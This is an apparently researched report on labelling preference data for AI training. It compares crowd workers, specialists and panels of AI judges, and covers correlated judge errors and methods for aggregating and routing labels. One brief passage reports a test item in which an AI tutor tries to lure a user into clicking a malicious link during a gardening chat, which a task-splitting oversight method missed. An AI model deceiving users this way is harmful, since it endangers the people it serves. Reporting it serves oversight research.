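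Shi and colleagues compared groups of people but have no record of assigning people to them at random. The assistants also had no web search, while the models they were compared with had it on two datasets. On one of those datasets, people's accuracy fell by 26 points when they saw Sonnet's suggestions, and an assistant with web search might have lowered it less.

Xu and colleagues found a milder version of the problem. On 122 low-confidence items, showing people GPT-5-mini's two likeliest answers raised individual accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points, which could be chance, where it was wrong. When the model was wrong, people adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time.

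The version of task splitting in this test gave wrong final answers on all 17 deception items. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a chat about gardening. The model divided the task into questions about weeds, groundcover and keeping cats away, and none of them was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

Professionals can also be misled by a model's incorrect advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with a language model's help. When the advice came with a supporting citation, physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time, up from 34%, but those who had been right resisted incorrect advice only 35% of the time, down from 92%. Jain and colleagues' evidence had no such effect on wrong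 items, perhaps because it came without a recommendation. A cautious pipeline would record the labeller's own answer before showing evidence and keep the model's verdict hidden.

### Why fact-checking went better

Jain and colleagues' router worked because people were better than the AI on low-confidence items. In Xu and colleagues' data, the 122 low-confidence items were hard for both the model and people. The model was right on 37.7% of them and the crowd majority on 35.2%, so handing them all to the crowd would have made the results slightly worse.

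The kind of task probably explains much of the difference. Someone who doubts a factual sentence can check it, even without special training. The later studies' gains also came largely from factual questions. Three of the four extra right answers in Xu and colleagues' best result came from questions people could research on the web. In Shi and colleagues' tests on such questions, the best router raised accuracy from Sonnet's 81.2% to 86.2%, but the same approach did not improve on Gemini's 89.2%.

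Jain and colleagues also had a simpler routing problem, with one task, one threshold and a confidence score based on up to 50 runs of a model trained for that task. Xu and colleagues used the model's stated confidence, averaged over repeated answers. Shi and colleagues fitted their rules across many datasets at once. None of the studies varied these features separately, so it isn't clear which mattered most.

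The AI models tested are also weaker than the best models of December 2026. Gemini 1.5 Pro is several generations old, GPT-5-mini was a small model from 2025, and Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview were not their makers' largest models. A stronger AI judge leaves less for people to correct, because the opportunity can't exceed the judge's error rate. If the judge is right on 95% of items, even an oracle router can add at most 5 points. But developers will collect feedback on harder items as models improve, so the opportunity won't necessarily shrink.

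Earlier research found a similar pattern. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. It did 0.46 better where people were better than the AI, and 0.54 worse where the AI was better. On most tasks in the 2026 trials, the AI was better, at least when compared with crowd workers.

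### The missing trial with specialists

All three studies recruited from general crowd pools. Some filtered for experience with AI tasks, but none matched a doctor to a medical question or a lawyer to a contract. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that using experts could change the results, especially on graduate-level science, where their crowd was right 44% of the time and GPT-5-mini was right 68% of the time.

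Using specialists instead of crowd workers could make a large difference. With the running project's crowd workers, the risk is almost three times the opportunity, so a router must choose pairs very carefully to improve accuracy. With matching specialists, the opportunity is more than twice the risk, and even sending them pairs at random improves accuracy. The weak results from crowd workers therefore don't show that routing to specialists would fail. Before paying for specialist routing, a developer should measure opportunity and risk by having specialists and the AI judge answer the same items independently.

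Language models can be more accurate than specialists. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compared a pair of specially trained language models with the majority verdict of 48 experts on 89 pitches for management research. The models were right on 62.9% of the pitches and the experts on 41.6%. Only the experts were right on 14.6%, and only the models on 36.0%. At least one source was right on 77.5%, which is the upper limit for routing between them, but the study didn't test a rule for reaching it.

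No later trial appears to have filled the gap as of early December 2026. The closest work comes from medicine. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) used past cases to simulate sending low-confidence diagnoses to clinicians. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reported 98.9% accuracy on one dataset, but only on the half of the cases that the AI handled itself. For AI judges, *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates uncertainty due to the judge's lack of knowledge from uncertainty due to disagreement among experts. Directing labels at the first kind removed 83% more error than directing them at total uncertainty. But the test used existing human labels, and picking the items with the fewest labels worked equally well.

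Simulations like these assume that specialists judge deferred items as well as any others, which may not be true. In Jabbour and colleagues' 2025 experiment, summarised in *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), clinicians who learned that a model had declined to answer missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians who had no model. A trial of routing to specialists would therefore need to measure their accuracy on the items the router sends them, and compare specialists who know that the AI judge was unsure with specialists who don't.

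## Panels of AI judges that make the same mistakes

Specialists are expensive, so a developer may prefer to take a majority vote of several AI judges. Nine judges at $0.02 each cost $0.18 per pair. If each were right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 98% of the time, more often than a specialist. Real panels do much worse because AI judges tend to be wrong about the same items.

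Crowd workers' errors were never fully independent either. In the duck experiment, whole groups of people counted grebes as ducks. But strangers on a crowd platform work alone, and many of their errors come from haste or guessing, which affect different items for different people. Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, developers tune them in similar ways, and a judging pipeline usually gives them all the same prompt. A misconception common in the training text can lead every judge on the panel to make the same mistake.

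*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Replacing weak judges with strong ones may therefore make a panel's errors more similar.

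### The effective number of votes

Suppose two judges are each wrong on 30% of items. If their errors were independent (a correlation of 0), both would be wrong on 9% of items. With a correlation of 0.391, both would be wrong on about 17%.

When k judges err independently, the variance of their average error is 1/k of a single judge's. An average correlation of ρ between pairs multiplies that variance by 1 + (k − 1)ρ. The panel is then only as steady as a smaller number of independent judges:

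effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct. The average correlation was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Panels of five of these judges average 1.96 effective votes, and at this correlation even an unlimited number of judges would supply only 1/0.391, about 2.6.

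Kohli repeated the test on three other tasks and predicted how accurate each panel would have been with independent votes, allowing for differences in difficulty:

| Task | Effective votes | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Prediction for independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second source | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Which explanation is likelier? | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
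| Which of two answers is better? | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The developer needs an answer key to know which judge is best. On the first task, the average judge was right 67.5% of the time, so the panel still beat a judge picked at random.

All nine judges agreed on 319 of the first 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 29 of those (9.1%). If their votes had been independent, a unanimous verdict would have been wrong only about once in 5,000 items.

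Some of these errors may be differences of opinion, since people disagreed about many of the items. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. Item difficulty also explains little of the correlation between the judges' errors. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, the correlation fell to 0.06. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the unshuffled correlation to 0.456. Kohli estimates that ten people would supply 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, but the estimate treats people as interchangeable, so it can't detect groups who share a misconception.

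More sophisticated ways of combining the votes hardly helped. On the first task, Dawid–Skene was right 70.7% of the time, less often than a simple majority. Weighting judges by their accuracy, which Kohli measured with the answer key, gave 72.2%. Across the four tasks, these two methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent votes. A third method, which gave less weight to judges with correlated errors, closed 21% of the gap on the preference task but made the panel less accurate on another.

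The effective number of votes doesn't directly give the panel's accuracy. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) predicts accuracy by letting the chance of a right vote vary from item to item. That chance follows a beta distribution with parameters p(1/ρ − 1) and (1 − p)(1/ρ − 1), where p is one judge's accuracy. On one benchmark, this reduced the typical error in predicted accuracy from 7.8 percentage points to 0.8. For AI judges that are right 80% of the time, the prediction is:

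| Judges | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 90% | 82% |
| 9 | 98% | 84% |

Moving from one judge to nine would add about 400 correct labels in the running project for an extra $1,600, or $4 each. That is much cheaper than paying specialists, so a panel can still be useful despite correlated errors. But the calculation assumes that the judges are equally accurate. When one judge is clearly better, weaker ones can outvote it. Removing any one of six judges from Kohli's first panel raised its accuracy.

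Other panels have had mixed results. *SynthAVE* (2026) checked product descriptions with 21 combinations of model and prompt. Their votes were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel beat every member. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that panels had no clear advantage over the best single judge on any of seven sets of items. It also examined 83 items on which a judging model called Jev was confident but wrong. The median verdict of three larger language models matched Jev's answer on 82 of them.

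### How shared errors reverse the skill estimates

Shared errors also distort the skill estimates that a router uses. Suppose a specialist and two AI judges all judge the running project's hard pairs. The specialist is right 90% of the time, and each AI judge is right 60% of the time. The AI judges make mostly the same mistakes, so they agree on 82% of the pairs, compared with 52% if their errors were independent. The specialist's errors are independent of theirs.

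In the notation of the agreement formula, with the specialist as labeller 1, c₂₃ is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64. The specialist agrees with each AI judge 58% of the time, so c₁₂ and c₁₃ are both 0.16. The formula then gives:

- Specialist: (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.64 = 0.04, so p₁ = 0.6.
- Each AI judge: (2p₂ − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.64 / 0.16 = 0.64, so p₂ = 0.9.

The estimates swap the accuracies of the AI judges and the specialist. A router would therefore send every hard pair to an AI judge, which costs $0.02 and appears to be right 90% of the time, and none to the specialist, who costs $30 and appears to be right 60% of the time. The developer would expect one AI judge to get 1,800 of the 2,000 hard pairs right, but it would get 1,200 right.

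Pooling the three sets of votes doesn't help. On average, 1,000 hard pairs produce:

| Votes | Pairs | Specialist right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 490 | 459 | 459 |
| Both AI judges against the specialist | 330 | 279 | 51 |
| AI judges disagree with each other | 180 | 162 | 162 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 672 |

With the reversed estimates, the Dawid–Skene model picks the same answers as the majority. The model would imply that 92% of these answers are right, but only 67% are. When both AI judges disagree with the specialist, the model would give odds of 54 to 1 that the AI judges are right, although the specialist is right on 85% of those pairs.

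Collecting more pairs wouldn't expose the mistake, because the reversed estimates fit the votes perfectly. Two independent AI judges with 90% accuracy and a specialist with 60% accuracy would produce the same 490, 330 and 180 pairs.

Much weaker correlation is enough to mislead the router:

| Correlation between the AI judges' errors | How often they agree | Specialist's estimated accuracy | Each AI judge's estimated accuracy |
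|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 90% | 60% |
| 0.125 | 58% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.391 | 71% | 62% | 82% |
| 0.625 | 82% | 60% | 90% |

Above a correlation of 0.125, the AI judges appear more skilled than the specialist. Every pair of judges on Kohli's first task was above this threshold, with correlations ranging from 0.161 to 0.603. The highest is close to the value in this example.

### Repairs that use only the votes

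In *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015) model each group of labellers who share errors as imperfect copies of one hidden source. To find the groups, they compare labellers four at a time. If all four err independently, c₁₂ × c₃₄ equals c₁₄ × c₂₃, because both products multiply the same four values of 2p − 1. If labellers 1 and 2 share errors, c₁₂ is too large and the products differ.

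Three labellers are too few for this test. Suppose the developer adds a second specialist, also right 90% of the time and independent of the first. The two specialists now agree on 82% of pairs, the two AI judges agree on 82%, and each specialist agrees with each AI judge on 58%. The developer can tell from the test that some labellers share errors, but not which ones, because the votes would be the same if the AI judges were the accurate pair and the specialists shared errors. Jaffe and colleagues' method compares several groups, and their main guarantee, for groups of equal size, requires at least four groups.

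An Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnetism, describes the links between judges directly. If each vote v is 1 for one answer and 0 for the other, the probability of a set of votes when the true answer is y is proportional to

exp(Σ hⱼvⱼ + Σ Wⱼₖvⱼvₖ)

Here hⱼ, which depends on y, describes judge j's tendency to vote 1. The coupling Wⱼₖ is positive if judges j and k tend to vote 1 together. If the couplings are the same whichever answer is true, the best rule is still a weighted vote, but with different weights. If they differ, the rule also has to take pairs of votes into account.

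Ignoring the dependence between judges can reverse a model's conclusion about which label is correct. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an example in which judges 1 and 3 usually agree, but on one item judge 1 votes 0 while judges 2 and 3 vote 1. A model that assumes independence puts the chance that the correct label is 1 at 97%, even with the correct error rate for each judge. Adding the correct couplings, which describe how pairs of judges vote together, lowers the chance to 4%, because this unusual pattern of votes is 25 times as likely when the correct label is 0.

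They also fitted the models to six AI judges' votes without an answer key. The version whose couplings between judges depend on the true answer was right on 90% of search-relevance items, 79% of comments rated for toxicity and 68% of summaries. A weighted vote that treated the judges as independent was right on 82%, 72% and 61%.

The specialist and two AI judges, however, provide too little data for an Ising model. Three labellers' votes give seven independent frequencies, but even the version with shared couplings has ten unknowns. The model fits the votes perfectly with the true accuracies and a strong coupling between the AI judges, but also with the reversed accuracies and no coupling. If the developer knew the coupling, the model would follow the specialist every time. Two agreeing AI judges would shift the odds by only 0.51/0.31, or 1.6 to 1, barely more than the 1.5 to 1 from one judge.

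*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) splits the variation that judges share into quality and confounders, which are other features that sway several judges at once, such as length. It first separates direct links between particular judges from a small number of hidden factors, and must then identify which factor is quality. By default, the version for numerical scores picks the factor behind the strongest shared variation.

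This default fails in the worked example. A single factor that affects the specialist with strength 0.2 and each AI judge with strength 0.8 reproduces all three agreement figures (0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64). The default would treat that factor as quality, leaving no agreement to attribute to a confounder. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest factor may not be quality, and suggest a small set of human-rated items as one way to choose the right factor.

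On real data, with panels of 11 to 20 small language models, CARE had the lowest error on all six scoring datasets, and one of its two versions was the most accurate method on five of the six datasets with two possible answers. But the choice of version matters. On one set of preferences, the first version was right 54% of the time and the second 70%, compared with 63% for the majority vote. In the same experiments, Dawid–Skene did much worse than the majority vote on two sets of preferences about helpfulness and safety, where it was right about 55% of the time and the majority vote 70%.

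Kohli argues that methods like CARE can't recover information that correlated votes don't contain, but hasn't tested this claim. The gains from CARE and Ising models suggest that simple voting wastes some information. But neither set of main results includes a comparison with the best single judge, which beat every combination of judges on three of Kohli's four tasks.

### Repairs that use other information

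A developer who knows which labellers are AI models can, for example, allow only one vote per model family. In the worked case, dropping one of the two AI judges removes the shared errors but leaves only two labellers, too few to estimate skill. If a second specialist is added, the agreement formula correctly estimates skill at 90% for each specialist and 60% for the remaining AI judge, provided the specialists' own errors are independent.

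The rule of choosing judges from different model families fails when those families share errors. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them, so choosing different families helped. In Kohli's first panel, the correlations were about 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them. Each of the three most correlated pairs included judges from two different families, and the highest correlation was 0.603, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel from 2.18 effective votes to 1.93. When estimating skill, a developer should therefore count all the AI judges together as one vote until there is evidence that their errors differ.

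Gold items are the most direct solution to the worked case, and few are needed. On 20 gold items from the hard pairs, the specialist would get about 18 right and each AI judge about 12. A given AI judge would have about a 2% chance of scoring at least as well as the specialist. If five matching specialists set each answer by majority vote, the 20 items would cost $3,000. The gold items need to come from the hard pairs, because 20 drawn from the whole project would include only about four hard ones.

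The answer key must also be independent of the AI judges. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others and found that this overrated models less accurate than the one supplying the key, since mistakes they shared with it counted as right answers. The effect was often larger for models from the same company as that model.

Labellers' reasons can also help when the majority is wrong. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, arrange several models' reasoning as a tree that branches where the models start to disagree. Another model then compares the arguments at each branch. The researchers trained this model on cases with known answers so that it wouldn't simply side with the majority. Across four benchmarks and four ways of combining small models, the method beat majority voting by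 about 3 points on average. When the majority was wrong but a minority was right, it found the right answer in 65% of cases on school maths problems and 82% on competition problems.

In the worked case, this method could help on the 330 pairs where both AI judges disagree with the specialist. But the model comparing the arguments may make the same mistake as the AI judges, and on the 31 pairs in every 1,000 that the specialist and both AI judges get wrong, none of the arguments supports the right answer.

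### Which verdicts to distrust

Instead of correcting the panel, a developer can try to identify its least reliable verdicts and send those to people. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, published in October 2026, compares several signals for this purpose. Its own score, SCUR, needs no answer key. It predicts each judge's preference from the other judges' and combines three measures:

- how close the panel's predicted preference is to 50–50
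- how uncertain each judge is, and how far its stated probability differs from the prediction
- how much the preferences shift when the two answers swap places or the marking instructions change

SCUR turns each measure into a percentile among similar items, so one very unusual value can raise the whole score. The results below are averages over five benchmarks, and the area under the curve shows how well each signal separates wrong verdicts from right ones:

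| Signal | Area under the curve | Wrong verdicts in the half rated safest |
|---|---|---|
| SCUR | 0.70 | 14.7% |
| Uncertainty of the judges' average probability | 0.67 | 17.4% |
| Uncertainty of the Dawid–Skene answer | 0.65 | 18.0% |
| Judges' average uncertainty | 0.63 | 20.3% |
| How evenly the votes split | 0.63 | 19.7% |

SCUR came first on every benchmark, but its lead was modest. Two benchmarks had only 83 and 40 test items, so their results are imprecise.

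Signals that use only the votes can't detect a unanimous mistake, because if all the judges choose the first answer, the votes are identical whether that answer is right or wrong. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* tested this by comparing only items on which every judge had voted the same way. Both vote-based signals necessarily scored 0.5, which is chance. The two signals based on the judges' probabilities scored 0.61 and 0.62, and SCUR scored 0.69. In one example, every judge chose the wrong chatbot answer, but their preferences shifted sharply when the answers swapped places, so SCUR gave the verdict a risk score of 0.97 out of 1.

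A mistake that the judges make confidently, whatever the order or the instructions, would still get a low risk score. The developer needs items with known answers to find out how common such mistakes are. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, asked three small language models whether factual claims were true, after changing a number or a name in half of the claims. When a number was wrong, all three models accepted the same false claim 3 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. When a name was wrong, they did so 18 times as often.

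The rule flags a panel when the correlation between its judges' misses is above 0.15, unanimous misses are more than 1.5 times as common as independence predicts, and the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. The same judges then recheck every claim the majority accepted, using a trusted reference text. With the references, they never unanimously accepted a false claim. On a control set with little shared error, the rule did not flag the panel in any of the ten trials. Skipping the recheck there avoided looking up references for about 28% of the claims and raised the share of false claims accepted by only 0.4 percentage points.

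The two AI judges in the worked case would exceed both limits. Their errors have a correlation of 0.625, and they are both wrong on 31% of hard pairs, almost twice the 16% expected if their errors were independent. Hard pairs with no reference text for a recheck would have to go to specialists.

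## Which methods carry over to preference data for large models

Most methods for estimating skill and routing items come from projects where many people answered the same short questions and each person answered many of them. Preference data for large models rarely have both features. Many datasets keep one label per pair, specialists judge few items each, and some answers take an hour to check.

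*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, is one of the most detailed public accounts of specialist labelling. It describes 40,476 comparisons with three to five labels each. More than 6,400 people took part, so the average person gave only about 20 to 30 labels. For the earlier *HelpSteer* dataset (2023), about 200 people rated 37,120 responses, an average of at least 186 per person.

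So few labels aren't enough to fit a detailed skill model. The NVIDIA labellers chose among six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". A confusion matrix for six options has 6 × 5 = 30 unknowns per person, about as many as the labels each person gave. Reducing the options to "Response 1 is better" and "Response 2 is better" leaves two unknowns per person.

Cleaning the data can also remove evidence about skill. Wang and colleagues kept the three labels on each comparison that agreed best, and dropped the comparison if those three differed widely. A skill model fitted to the remaining labels would overrate everyone, because the filter removes labels that look like mistakes. If there were only two options, at least three of any five labels would match, so the three kept labels would agree perfectly even if everyone guessed. The dataset's agreement score of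 0.89, where 1 is perfect, is therefore weak evidence of individual skill.

Other items take far longer to judge. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals from 44 occupations compare work by AI models and people, such as spreadsheets and slide decks. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, and the set had only five tasks per occupation. Two experts agreed 71% of the time. If every comparison had a right answer, there were no ties, and experts made errors independently, the agreement formula would put each expert's accuracy at 82%. But the experts also considered style and format, so some of the disagreement may reflect differences in taste.

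The main methods fit such data to different degrees:

| Method | What it needs | Is that available? | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawid–Skene and its extensions | Several labellers on the same items, and a fixed set of answers | Not when each pair gets one label | Give a sample of pairs to at least three labellers, and reduce the options to two |
| Adaptive number of labels | Cheap, quick repeat labels | From crowd workers, but not for checks that take an hour | Set a low maximum, then send the item to a specialist |
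| Bandit routing | Many labels per labeller on each kind of item | For AI judges, as in BayesianRouter, but seldom for specialists | Start from qualifications and group averages |
| Choosing labellers by rationality (β) | Many comparisons per person, and shared preferences | Seldom | Estimate one β per group and topic |
| Learning to defer | Right answers from an independent source, and each person's own labels | For code that a machine can test and facts with a reference | Build a training sample for each field |
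| Confidence thresholds for AI judges | About 500 human-labelled pairs of the same kind | Usually | Recalibrate for each field |

Free text and long agent runs, in which a model takes many steps to complete a task, don't have a fixed set of answers. The developer has to turn them into choices between two results or lists of yes-or-no checks before using most of these methods.

### Measuring skill costs more than computing it

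Computing power doesn't limit the use of EM on large preference datasets. Each round goes through the labels twice, once in each step, and does a small calculation for every possible answer, so the work grows in proportion to the number of labels. With three labels on each of 40 million pairs and two possible answers, 200 rounds would take about 100 billion simple operations, which a laptop could do in a few minutes.

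Measuring skill is much more expensive. To estimate an accuracy p to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, a developer needs

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / 0.05²

gold items. That is 246 for someone who is right 80% of the time. In the running project, where a specialist's judgement costs $30, measuring one person in one field costs $7,380. If each judgement took an hour at $180, it would cost $44,280 and occupy the specialist for six weeks.

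Entry tests are much shorter. The training course for *HelpSteer* ended with a test on 35 sample responses. A test with 35 gold items has a margin of error of 13 percentage points for a labeller with 80% accuracy.

Agreement between labellers on ordinary pairs can replace some of the gold items. If three specialists are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the developer can estimate each person's accuracy to within about 5 points from 200 pairs that all three judge. The developer can also use the labels from those pairs.

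### Pooling people and fields

Pooling uses what the developer knows about similar people to estimate the skill of one person. Suppose the running project has 30 specialists, ten in each field. At 246 gold answers per estimate, the cost depends on how finely the developer divides them:

| What the developer estimates | Estimates | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Each specialist in all three fields | 90 | $664,200 |
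| Each specialist in their own field | 30 | $221,400 |
| The average specialist in each field | 3 | $22,140 |
| The average specialist inside and outside their own field | 2 | $14,760 |

The first option costs more than twice as much as having specialists label all 10,000 pairs. These figures exclude the cost of the answer key. If five specialists set each answer, 246 gold items in each of three fields would add $110,700, although the same items could be used to test every specialist.

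A developer can also combine the average with each person's own record, as the hierarchical version of Dawid–Skene does:

estimated accuracy = (right answers + m × group average) / (gold items + m)

Here m is the weight given to the group average, measured in gold items. It equals μ(1 − μ)/τ² − 1, where μ is the group's average accuracy and τ is the standard deviation of true accuracy across labellers. If μ is 80% and τ is 5 percentage points, m is 63. If τ is 10 points, m is 15.

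A specialist who gets 12 of 20 gold items right has a raw score of 60%, but her estimate is 75% if m is 63 and 69% if m is 15. Pooling protects a good specialist from an unlucky test, but it also hides specialists whose accuracy really is unusual. When m is 63, a specialist whose true accuracy is 60% has to judge about 63 gold items before her estimate typically falls to 70%.

Pooling labels also works badly when groups of labellers differ. The labelling firm Scale AI supplied NVIDIA's labellers for general questions, science and code, and another firm, Translated, supplied those for other languages. Scale AI's labellers gave more strong preferences, and Translated's gave more mild ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the firms may have trained people differently, or that the prompts in other languages were easier. A developer who buys labels from several firms should check each firm's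 average preference strength before pooling them.

Measuring each specialist's accuracy would probably not be worth the cost. If the accuracy of the ten specialists in a field has a standard deviation of 5 points, the best is about 7.7 points more accurate than the average. Sending all 2,000 hard pairs to the best specialist in each field would then add about 154 right labels. Finding those specialists would cost $221,400, or about $1,400 per extra right label, compared with $100 for matching pairs to the right profession. A project 50 times as large would spread the cost over more pairs, but each of the three best specialists would have almost three years of full-time work.

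The survey of RLHF by Liu, Shi and Sun mentions another form of pooling, in which a model predicts a labeller's reliability from their background. An oncologist who is new to labelling would start with the estimate for oncologists. The survey leaves open when sparse and conflicting comparisons are enough to estimate what a person or group prefers.

### Choosing which pairs people check

Because measuring each person's skill is expensive, some pipelines treat all human labellers as a single source and choose only which pairs to give them. The largest of these, described in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, started with 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million.

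The first stage combined people and language models over eight rounds:

1. People checked a set of pairs under a written protocol, to serve as gold items.
2. A reward model trained on AI-labelled pairs, and the researchers tested it on the gold items.
3. For each gold item, the pipeline looked for similar unchecked pairs. It took eight if the reward model had picked the wrong answer, and fewer the more confident it was in the right one. At 60% confidence it took four, and at 90% one.
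4. Several language models labelled the new pairs after seeing similar examples that people had labelled.

The second stage used no new human labels. One of its filters compared each pair's original label with the choice of a reward model trained only on human-checked pairs. It kept the pair if the two matched and the label also matched either the language models' verdict or the choice of the best reward model from the first stage. People who reviewed a sample agreed with 86% of the labels the pipeline had kept based on the two reward models and with 92% of its reversals.

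It isn't clear how many pairs people checked. The paper reports fewer than 500,000, but the annotators' stated weekly pace implies only about 80,000 to 120,000 over the whole project. Either figure is less than 2% of the number of pairs the pipeline kept.

In a test of one round, pairs filtered by language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while pairs filtered by people raised it by 2.3. The gain also depended on the information and tools people had. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the score by 0.4 points. Guidelines for each pair increased the gain to 1.1, and adding search engines and language models increased it to 3.2. Each condition used a different set of pairs, which could account for up to 0.6 points, so only the improvement from 1.1 to 3.2 is clearly larger than that.

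If human labellers consult language models, their labels may contain the same mistakes as the AI judges' labels. Wang and colleagues allowed web searches but banned language models.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* also reverses the usual idea of deferring the hardest pairs to people. People mainly checked objective, uncontroversial pairs, and language models labelled the new pairs that resembled the reward model's mistakes. The annotators weren't experts in every field, and the paper argues that, without paying for experts, language models with search tools were the only practical choice for some specialised questions. Its results therefore support using human-checked examples to guide AI judges, but they don't show that people should get the hardest pairs.

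Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, did send people the pairs that looked mislabelled. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels.
2. For each pair, the developer subtracts the reward model's score for the losing answer from its score for the winning one. Sorting the pairs by this margin produces a falling curve.
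3. The developer finds two bends in the curve. Pairs before the first bend, the "elbow", have large margins and mostly correct labels. After the second, the "knee", the margins drop steeply and many labels are wrong.
4. If a pair's margin is as far below zero as the elbow is above it, or further, the developer reverses the label without asking anyone. People label pairs starting from that point on the curve.
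5. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on AI-labelled pairs a safe distance before the knee. The process then repeats.

Xu and colleagues ran this on a quarter of each dataset. On chat answers, human labels for 6% of the full dataset raised accuracy from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6%. On summaries, human labels for 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Human labels on the same number of random pairs produced about a sixteenth of that improvement on chat answers and a fifth on summaries.

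Choosing the right pairs wasn't enough alone. In a test that used chat answers and started with a weaker language model, five rounds of the full method raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. Without the repeated human labels and the safe distance from the knee, accuracy reached only 75.8%, because the many AI labels outweighed the few human ones.

The figures of 6% and 7% probably understate the human effort a new project would need. The "human" labels came from existing datasets. Before the experiments, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all of these labels, reversed the ones it disagreed with (25% of the chat labels and 20% of the summary labels), and treated the result as the truth. Reversing the labels produced better language models, according to an AI judge. But the resulting labels already reflected what one reward model had learned from every human label, so another reward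 model could probably reproduce them more easily than fresh human judgements.

In the running project, specialist labels on 6% of pairs would cost $18,000. A developer could try the method at that price, but should measure the result on separate gold items labelled by specialists.

### How laboratories find and match specialists

Public accounts mostly describe how companies screen specialists and which broad field they assign them to. For GDPval, OpenAI required at least four years of experience in the occupation, and the experts averaged 14. Candidates also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Graders then judged work from their own occupation.

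NVIDIA matched people to tasks by broader categories. Labellers needed a relevant degree for science and engineering tasks, software engineering work experience for code, and fluency in the language for tasks in other languages. The code category covered 14 programming languages, so a qualified labeller could still have received tasks in an unfamiliar one.

PYMNTS reports that AI laboratories also recruit specialists through intermediaries such as Mercor. To join Mercor, one writer answered an AI interviewer's questions about her CV and then had to accept a background check and monitoring software on her computer, according to 凤凰网. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

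Such work can be too unstable to produce a long record of a labeller's skill. Mercor paused the writer's project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. The next offer involved an introductory session 45 minutes after she signed the contract. Managers called the AI company only "the client". A laboratory that hires through an intermediary in this way can't track each person's accuracy over time unless the intermediary keeps a record and shares it.

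Laboratories and labelling firms have published very little about what happens after they admit a labeller, such as whether a person's past mistakes affect which items they get next. Their use of degrees and occupations to match labellers to tasks is well documented, but there is little public evidence on whether they use Dawid–Skene, bandits or learned routers to assign specialists.

### Having specialists write the criteria

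A developer can also have specialists write marking criteria and let AI judges apply them. According to 凤凰网, AI companies have spent billions of dollars on such criteria. Software can often test whether code works, and the companies want similar tests for work such as financial analysis and advertising copy.

This saves money only if the developer reuses the criteria often enough. Suppose a specialist needs three hours at $180 an hour to write criteria for one question. The same $540 would pay for 18 direct judgements at $30 each. A model may write far more than 18 answers to the same question during reinforcement learning, so the criteria soon pay for themselves. If one comparison takes the specialist an hour, they pay for themselves after three comparisons. But if each question in the running project appears only once, criteria are a poor choice, because writing them for 10,000 questions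 would cost $5.4 million.

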